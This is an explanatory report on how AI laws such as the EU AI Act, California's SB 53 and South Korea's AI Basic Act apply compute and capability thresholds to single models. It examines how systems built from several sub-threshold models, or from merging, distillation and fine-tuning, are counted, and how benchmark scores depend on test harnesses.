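# Multi-model AI systems and capability thresholds written for single models

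## Models, systems and the thresholds that apply to them

Some laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to the most powerful models, usually defined by a threshold for the computing power used in training or for ability in tests. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such rules apply to each model separately, but many AI products contain several models joined by ordinary software, and a builder can make one entirely from models below the threshold. How much that matters depends on what capabilities the combination adds and whether other rules apply to the builder.

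### Models and what surrounds them

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training, and an architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. A model does nothing until a program feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. The model and the program together make a system.

Regulators have drawn this boundary loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews regulations, standards and academic papers and finds 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term, but only 43 of an AI model. The paper's own proposal is the one given above, and it fits the AI Act, whose Recital 97 treats models as components that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The boundary can determine who is held responsible. The paper describes a Chinese case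 in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, on the ground that the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

Two chatbots that pass messages to each other are two models. A mixture-of-experts network is closer to the boundary between one model and several. In this kind of network, a trained switch sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Sun and colleagues count the whole network as one model, because the experts and the switch work together on a single output and nobody designed the experts to run separately.

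A compound system is software that combines several models, or many calls to one model, with tools and code to do a task. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the other components (search engines, memory, code interpreters) and D the design that connects them. Two systems with identical models can therefore differ in everything else. The choice between a compound system and a single model is often an engineering decision. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose makers can handle object detection either by training a separate network for each sensor and combining the predictions, or by training one network on all the sensors at once.

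A scaffold is the code, prompts, memory and tools around a model that let it work on longer tasks. An orchestrator is a model or ordinary program that determines which component handles each task, what information each component gets, and how to combine the results. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls this the control logic and treats it as the defining feature of such systems. A configuration is everything a tester fixes before a test: the models, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the available computing power and the skill of the person using the system.

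### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips.

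Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses when someone runs it. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute depends on the user, who can let the model reason for longer or have it try the same problem a thousand times. These choices may change the results even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Ways of combining models

The simplest compound system contains only one model. It attempts the same problem many times and keeps the best answer. This requires a way to recognise a good answer, such as a test suite for computer code or a second model acting as judge.

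Voting combines several answers without a judge. The builder takes the most common answer or sets another rule for counting votes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of code review in which several differently worded prompts each look for security flaws, and any one of them can flag the code. The voters can also be different models. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey of such methods, *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!*, that these ensembles need members with diverse but comparable abilities.

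With routing, a classifier sends each question to one specialist model. Anthropic's guide suggests routing for sorting customer queries, or for sending easy questions to a cheaper model. Since only one model answers each question, a pure router can't beat its best specialist on that question, but it can do better than any single specialist across a range of questions.

An orchestrator with workers has no such built-in ceiling. A central model breaks a task into pieces, hands them to other models and combines the results, deciding on the pieces as it goes. In *SciOrch* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, orchestrates a pool of 16 commercial models to answer hard science questions. At each step the orchestrator receives the question, the history so far and the list of available models, then either delegates a sub-problem to one of them or submits a final answer. Each reply is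 added to the history before the next step. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) also trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to direct tools as well as specialist and generalist models. In designs like these, one worker's output can become another's input, so the system can attempt a chain of steps that no single worker could finish.

Merging is a different kind of operation, because it ends with a new model. The builder takes the weights of two or more models and averages them, number by number:

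θ* = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ

Here each θ is one model's full set of weights, and each α is that model's share of the mix. This kind of merging works only when the models have the same architecture and compatible weights, which in practice mostly means that they started as copies of one pre-trained model. Lu and colleagues note that nobody can merge LLaMA with Qwen this way. A merged model has its own weights, and a threshold can apply to it as a single model, though how much compute to attribute to it is a separate question.

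Merging models has the strictest requirements, voting has looser ones, and orchestration has the loosest. Models that exchange text do not need to share an architecture or ancestry, and the builder does not need to have their weights. SciOrch, for example, reached its workers over the internet through their owners' ordinary commercial interfaces.

### Two kinds of threshold

A compute threshold classifies a model by the amount of compute used to train it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes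 the 10^25 figure as under review.

California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They must also report critical incidents, normally within 15 days but within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Executive Order 14110 introduced a federal reporting rule in 2023, also with a threshold of 10^26, but the rule lapsed when the order was revoked.

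A capability threshold is set at a test result or at a described dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without expert help. The leading companies' own safety policies rely mainly on these thresholds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and, depending on the results, restricts access to the weights or adds safeguards against misuse. Under the AI Act, too, a model counts as posing systemic risk if tests show high-impact capabilities, regardless of its compute, and the Commission can also designate one by decision.

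Either kind of threshold can affect open release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it, change it or combine it with other models, and nobody can recall it. The AI Act exempts providers of models under free and open-source licences from two documentation duties, but under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. Company policies can be stricter, because a developer whose policy requires it to guard a model's weights cannot publish them.

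The two thresholds are meant to be applied in sequence. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look, and capability evaluations to determine which precautions a model needs. The compute threshold therefore has a disproportionate effect, because a regulator may never test a model that falls below it.

### Why the single model became the unit

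When rule-makers chose these thresholds, training compute was a good guide to ability. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's training compute and its error at predicting text, and models with lower error tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to avoid a rule usually gets a weaker model, which roughly serves the rule's purpose. High compute is also expensive, so small firms escape the burden.

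Capability tests have fewer of these advantages, but they also apply naturally to a model, because it has a developer, a release date and a fixed set of weights to examine. Frontier training runs cost so much that only a handful of companies could attempt them, and Goemans and colleagues trace the focus on developers to that concentration. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) makes a similar point about law, arguing that the rules were shaped around a few laboratories running a few very long computations. He compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them addresses inference.

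Heim and Koessler expressly classify calls to other models as part of the "system" rather than the model, and they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. A rule that starts from the model is simple to administer, but it does little to address how models are combined into systems.

### A system of twelve models

Suppose an assistant consists of one general orchestrator and eleven narrow specialists, including one that writes code, one that reads chemistry papers and one that plans laboratory work. If training each of the twelve models took 9×10^24 FLOP, each is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. Together they total 1.08×10^26 FLOP, which is more than ten times the EU threshold and just over California's. Each specialist can answer questions alone, so by Sun and colleagues' test the assistant is a system of twelve models, not a mixture of experts. The total is the same whether one company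 trained all twelve models or the builder downloaded them from twelve different companies.

The component models are still subject to some regulation. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The provider of such a model must at least have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The component models avoid the systemic-risk tier as long as nobody finds that any of them individually has high-impact capabilities.

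Twelve models trained separately may have spent much of their compute learning the same grammar and facts, so their total of 1.08×10^26 FLOP is not evidence that together they are as capable as one model trained with that much compute. SciOrch shows that people build systems with this structure, but its workers are commercial models, which are not necessarily below any threshold.

### The argument in four premises

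The case that single-model thresholds leave a gap runs as follows.

1. Thresholds are triggered by properties of one model.
2. A system can be more capable than each of its parts.
3. The excess can reach the level a threshold is meant to catch, using only sub-threshold parts.
4. No other rule catches whoever assembles the system.

If all four hold, someone can build what the thresholds exist to catch without anyone coming under the duties that go with it.

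The second premise is much weaker than the third. Goemans and colleagues use the term "systems gain" for capability that comes from what people build around a model after training, such as tools and scaffolds. Other models should count too. Such a gain could be real and still leave the twelve-part assistant well short of a single frontier model. The third premise holds only if the gain is large, it appears in abilities that the threshold-setters worry about, and no part exceeds the threshold by itself. A demonstration that uses even one frontier model as a worker does not establish this. Adding up the parts' FLOP does not establish it either, because compute thresholds are a proxy for ability.

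The last premise is a claim about law and company practice, and some existing laws may supply the missing rule. The AI Act regulates systems as well as models, and the European Commission considers the existing definitions of both sufficient to cover AI agents. Goemans and colleagues point to product liability, data protection and consumer law, which often apply to a company that builds a system on someone else's model.

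## What a training-compute threshold counts when models are combined

Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies its 10^25 FLOP threshold to a single general-purpose model, based on the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The European Commission adds several models' compute together when a developer fuses them into one set of weights, but not when the models stay separate and exchange messages.

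### What counts in the European Union

The Act explains what compute to count mostly in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. Recital 111 includes compute used before deployment for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

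A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. It must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This always includes the operations that directly adjusted the weights. If the provider merged existing models or started from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Generating it takes forward passes, which produce output without changing the model's weights. If the data is not public, the provider must count the compute for those passes, including the passes that produced discarded samples. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

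The exclusions matter just as much for combined models. A provider need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. It can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned, and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs during training. Most importantly, it can leave out the training of any parent model used in distillation, which trains a new "student" model on an existing model's outputs.

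Treating merging and distillation so differently is hard to justify if compute is supposed to indicate capability. In both cases the new model inherits abilities produced by an earlier training run. The provider counts all of that earlier compute after a merge, but after distillation it counts at most the compute used to run the parent model. The reason may be practical, since a developer who trains on the outputs of another company's model often can't find out how much compute that company used to train it.

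The count is also approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 9×10^24 FLOP, like each of the twelve in the earlier example, could have used 1.17×10^25 and still be within the accepted margin.

### Narrow models

The presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicative criterion for identifying them. A model trained with less compute is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather.

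The exception for narrow models has no upper limit, so even a very large one would stay out of the systemic-risk tier. In the twelve-model assistant, a specialist that can only produce laboratory protocols might fall outside the general-purpose rules altogether. A code-writing specialist that began as a chatbot probably would not, because it can still hold a conversation and summarise a contract.

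The Commission applies this test to one model at a time. But several narrow models can together cover a wide range of tasks, and the orchestrator that directs them can be an ordinary program. A builder could then have a broadly capable system in which no single model is general-purpose.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often adapt models that someone else trained. The European Commission treats the company making the change as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 3×10^24 FLOP to meet this test.

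If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model is in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 if it is not. Oddly, for original models just below the systemic-risk threshold, this makes the limit much lower for companies that don't know the figure. A company that knows its starting model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train can use 3×10^24 on changes before it becomes a provider, while a company that doesn't know can use only about 3.3×10^22, or one-ninetieth as much.

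For most models, the new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the new provider also takes on that tier's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the one-third threshold.

### American and South Korean definitions

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used to train a single model over its history. The total compared with the threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition contains no rule for merged weights, synthetic data or systems of several models.

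The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The lapsed federal order, Executive Order 14110, was vaguer. It did not even make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They also describe SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which came closer to regulating systems. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model combined with other software, so the bill would have covered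 some compound systems, but only those with at least one model already above its threshold.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the main exception to the single-model pattern. It places safety duties on operators of AI *systems* whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. The Act does not specify how to calculate cumulative compute for a system that contains several models. The twelve-model assistant would pass the threshold if officials added up the compute of all its models, which comes to 1.08×10^26 operations, but would fall short by a factor of eleven if they counted only the largest model.

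### One assistant, four constructions

A builder can turn the twelve models into a product in at least four ways, and the rules give different answers for each.

**Merging the weights.** Merging works only for models with compatible weights, so suppose that all twelve started from one pre-trained model. The shared run took 8×10^24 FLOP, and each specialist's further training took another 1×10^24. Counting the shared run twelve times, once for each model, gives a total of 1.08×10^26 FLOP, while counting it only once gives 2×10^25 (8×10^24 + 12×10^24). The guidelines require the provider to include the compute behind the combined weights, but they contain no rule for training that the models share. The merged model exceeds the European threshold on either count. It exceeds California's only on the larger count, and only if the other models' training counts as part of a modification.

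It is less clear who the provider would be. If a company merges models that it downloaded, the "modification" might be only the averaging of weights, which takes almost no compute and is far below a third of the original compute. It might also include the training behind the other eleven models. Even if the modification is below the one-third mark, the Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, because the mark is only indicative.

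**Calling the models separately.** The Commission does not add together the training compute of models that are called separately. Each developer remains the provider of its own model, and the builder is the provider of the system, with whatever duties the Act attaches to that kind of system. The builder becomes a model's provider only if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the builder sells a system containing the model there anyway. A builder could become the provider of all twelve models this way, but it would then have twelve separate counts of 9×10^24 FLOP, each below the threshold.

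**Training a new model on the assistant's outputs.** The European Commission gives six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) as a standard approximation of training compute. About two of the six are for the forward pass, so generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Suppose a developer uses 5×10^24 FLOP to train a new model on text generated entirely by one of the twelve components, which is the same size as the new model. If the developer kept one text in ten, then for every token it kept, it used about 20 operations per parameter on generating text, including the discarded text, and 6 on training.

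If the data stays private, generating it adds about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 2.2×10^25, more than twice the European threshold. If the data is publicly accessible, the total is 5×10^24, half the threshold. The 1.08×10^26 FLOP used to train the twelve parents doesn't count in either case. A developer might not want to publish such a dataset, since competitors could train on it, but a group that releases its models openly would have little reason to keep it private.

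**Fine-tuning one part.** Suppose the code-writing model gets another 2×10^24 FLOP of training, for a total of 1.1×10^25. If its own developer does the training, the model passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If another company does it, that company has used 22% as much compute as the original training. Under the working test, this is less than the third needed to make the company a provider, and the original developer is not responsible for changes that others make. No provider then has to notify the Commission, although the model's total training compute exceeds the threshold.

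| How the builder uses the twelve models | Compute under the EU guidelines | Above 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges them, counting the shared run once | 2×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Merges them, counting every full history | 1.08×10^26 | Yes | Yes, if all the runs count |
| Calls them through an orchestrator | 9×10^24 each | No | No |
| Trains a new model on private outputs | 2.2×10^25 | Yes | No |
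| Trains a new model on public outputs | 5×10^24 | No | No |
| Fine-tunes one part, as its developer | 1.1×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Fine-tunes one part, as another company | 1.1×10^25 | Yes, but usually with no new provider | No |

Some of these differences are unrelated to capability. The new model has the same weights whether or not its developer publishes the training data, and the fine-tuned model can have the same weights whichever company fine-tuned it.

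A student model trained to imitate the orchestrated assistant will often be weaker than the assistant, since the student has to fit the work of twelve specialists into one set of weights. Yet a student trained on the assistant's private outputs triggers the presumption of systemic risk, even though the assistant does not. New York's distillation clause would not have applied, because none of the twelve parent models was a frontier model.

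### The loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to gain capability without increasing the training compute that counts toward a threshold, and they proposed a fix for each. The guidelines have since closed some of these gaps.

The 15% threshold for fine-tuning is meant to separate ordinary adjustment from retraining that is labeled fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and counting all of it would include work done to make a model safer. The threshold is therefore based on the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. The calculation uses a scaling law in which test loss (the model's prediction error) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so the calculation treats a 2%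 improvement as the smallest that is clearly real. That improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which is rounded up to 15%.

The Commission instead counts all of a provider's own fine-tuning, but its working test treats another company as a provider only if it has used more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, the 22% fine-tune in the example is enough to improve the model measurably, but under the Commission's test it is too little to make the modifier a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos would also add successive rounds of fine-tuning together. Under the one-third test, two companies in turn could each add 30% to the code-writing model, taking it to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, without either becoming a provider.

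Pistillo and Villalobos's second loophole is the use of trained models to teach new ones, through distillation and related techniques. They estimate that this can save up to a factor of ten in compute, and suggest lowering the European threshold to 10^24 for models made this way. The estimate is shaky because it relies partly on students that are a tenth the size of their teachers, which does not show that they matched their teachers with a tenth of the compute. In the direct comparison that the paper plots, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would justify a threshold of about 4×10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that the experiments behind their estimate were not designed to measure such savings.

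They also suggest regulating any student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The Commission instead excluded the teacher's training from the count. A company that distils its own large model may not be able to rely on this exclusion, because the Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly and mentions distillation as a step it can include. The exclusion is safer for a developer that distils other developers' models. A rule about teachers above the threshold would not cover a student distilled from twelve teachers that are each below it.

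A developer can also expand a trained model by adding untrained parameters and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos found compute savings of 20% to 76% in published experiments. The guidelines now require a developer who starts from existing weights to count the compute used to produce them, so splitting the work into two stages no longer hides any of it. Expansion still makes training more efficient, and a FLOP count doesn't measure that gain.

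The loophole closest to the orchestrated assistant is inference compute. In the paper's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations per request. Raising that to 10^14 could improve its performance about as much as training it with 100 times more compute, or 10^26 FLOP. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. According to the paper, expensive requests make this unattractive for a product with many users. The cost matters less to someone who needs only a few very good answers.

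An orchestrator's calls to other models are inference compute, so they don't count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The paper's proposed fix covers a single model that runs for longer, but it includes no method for crediting a system with what its separate models learned in training. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques that still need study.

### Adding up the parts

An obvious fix is to add up the training compute of every model in a system. The twelve-model assistant would then exceed both the European and Californian thresholds, and builders could no longer avoid the rules by keeping their models separate.

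The summed compute is not reliably related to capability. Under the scaling law above, putting twelve times as much compute into a single training run lowers a model's test loss by about 31%, while twelve separate runs leave each model's loss unchanged. The models may complement one another, but the law doesn't predict by how much.

Overcounting would also bring in systems that raise little concern. A help desk that routes questions to one of three models, each trained with 4×10^24 FLOP, would total 1.2×10^25 and qualify as a systemic risk. So would two copies of one 6×10^24 model that check each other's work. A regulator could avoid double-counting the copies by counting each training run once. That would also reduce the total for twelve specialists with a common ancestor from 1.08×10^26 to 2×10^25. It would not reduce the total for twelve unrelated models, even if they had learned much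 the same things from much the same data.

The builder may not know which training-compute figures to add. SciOrch, for example, uses commercial models as workers, and their owners often don't disclose training compute and can replace a model at any time. An official would also have to decide whether to count models that the orchestrator could call but rarely does.

The sum can also be too low. If a builder calls one model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP a thousand times and keeps the best answer, the total is still 9×10^24. The total rises when a system combines different models but not when it calls the same model repeatedly, though both can add capability.

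A better measure would be the compute a single model would need to match the whole system. Pistillo and Villalobos describe something similar for recycled models, which they call "adjusted compute". But a regulator would have to test the assembled system to find this figure. By then the regulator would already have the capability results, and would have lost the convenience of a number known before training begins.

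### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler can accept most of these faults because they want to use compute only to decide which models get capability tests, and a filter for that purpose doesn't have to be exact. If it selects too many models, some will be tested unnecessarily.

The EU lets a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results as support. The burden of proof is on the provider. Its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case, and it can't avoid them by citing planned safeguards.

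No equivalent procedure exists for a system that the filter misses. The builder of an orchestrated assistant has no number to report and no duty to notify anyone, so the capability tests may never begin. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative because of the model's capabilities or impact, but it would judge each of the twelve models separately, and perhaps none would qualify. Heim and Koessler's defence works well for merged weights, where the guidelines err towards counting too much, but badly for separate models, where the count leaves out the combination.

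### The 10^25 figure in 2026

The threshold has been under political pressure for more than a year, mostly from people who think it is too low. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

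Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The official consolidated text of Article 51 from 27 July 2026 keeps the old figure. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August. Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* how the Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those in the systemic-risk tier.

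Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law. The Commission probably cannot use that power to add up the training compute of separate models in a system, because the Article classifies individual models. Raising the threshold would ease the burden on developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also let larger component models stay below it. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, each of the twelve models could use 9×10^25 FLOP, and an orchestrator could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP of training without any single model reaching the threshold.

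## What a capability threshold measures

A model's training compute is the same no matter who uses the model, but its test results depend partly on the software around it. A reported score of 70% is therefore incomplete unless the configuration is also specified, and so is a threshold defined by a score.

### One set of weights, two results

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares how many actions it needs with how many human testers needed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. If a law set a threshold at 80% on this test, the same weights would fall below it with the standard set-up and above it with the adapted one.

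No regulator uses ARC-AGI-3 this way, and solving puzzle games is not dangerous. The test is useful here because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, has published results from both set-ups and explained how they differ. They use different harnesses, the usual word among testers for scaffolds. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

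OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly at the games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

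OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it tested the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher score did not come from spending more, since the adapter runs cost between $17,000 and $24,000 and the standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000.

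ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, it scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort. Three of the six effort settings would have exceeded a 50% threshold. With the adapter, all six scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

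| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably adapted) | 16.5 |

The second figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one number per model and no mention of the harness. The table's numbers for the other three models match their adapted scores, so Fable's is probably an adapted score too. Fable 5.2 would then trail GPT-6.2 Astra by 2 points on the adapted harness, although it leads by 11 on the standard one. A regulator could not convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed number of points.

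Mixing the two kinds also distorts trends. The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the July figure comes from the official harness without OpenAI's settings. The comparable figure for GPT-6 is closer to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, but a regulator comparing the listed figures would overestimate it.

The tester doesn't control the whole configuration either, because a model can build much of its own scaffold. In a third set-up, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra an empty, isolated workspace where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

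The user's skill matters too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds GPT-6.2 Astra very useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, but poor at working out what a user wants. He also notes that Fable 5.2 leads a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort setting, but ties with its rivals one setting lower.

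### What the rule has to specify

Write S(m, c) for the score of model m in configuration c. A rule with threshold T can then mean at least two things:

- S(m, c₀) ≥ T, where c₀ is one configuration that the rule names;
- max S(m, c) ≥ T, where the maximum is over every configuration in some permitted set.

With T at 80% and the standard harness as c₀, GPT-6.2 Astra is below the threshold on the first reading but above it on the second if the permitted set includes the adapter. A rule that doesn't specify which configurations an evaluator should assume leaves the classification to whoever runs the test.

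In a compound system, each model's configuration c includes the other models. Suppose the twelve-model assistant from the earlier example scores 85%. That score is a result for the orchestrator, with the eleven specialists in its configuration, and equally for the model that reads chemistry papers, with the orchestrator and the ten other specialists in its configuration. If the rule takes the best score over all configurations, this one run puts all twelve models above the threshold.

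Taken literally, the same rule would cover almost any model, because a very weak model that forwards every question to GPT-6.2 Astra and copies the answer would score about as well as Astra. To avoid this, a rule has to limit what testers may add to the model, or require them to measure how far the score falls when they remove the model. ARC Prize's two harnesses avoid the problem because neither adds a second model.

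### Designation in the European Union

Even without the compute presumption, a general-purpose model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides it belongs there. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt that decision.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, and a comparison with those models makes sense only if both systems are tested in similar configurations. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is well behind Fable 5.2 when both use the standard harness, but well ahead if Astra's adapted score is compared with Fable's standard score.

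When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. The criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it has access to. The drafters evidently expected a model's surroundings to affect its capabilities.

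Those words might also cover some compound systems. An orchestrator can call another model as a tool, and ToolOrchestra's small orchestrator was trained to call both models and ordinary tools. The Commission could plausibly examine the general model at the centre of the twelve-model assistant, treat the eleven specialists as tools it has access to, and designate the general model based on what all twelve do together.

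This reading would place the systemic-risk duties on the provider of the orchestrating model, which may have released it long before someone else connected the specialists. That provider could evaluate its model again but could not dismantle the assistant. The reading fails if the orchestrator is an ordinary program, because the Act allows the Commission to designate only general-purpose models.

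The Annex also includes criteria on users, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union can use it. A model with unremarkable test scores might therefore qualify if many builders chose it as a component. Counting registered users works better for models sold as an online service than for open-weight ones, since a company that downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't have to register with anyone.

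### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a capability threshold for cyber abilities. It directs several federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "AI models" and to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

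The consequences of qualifying are mild. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly says this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

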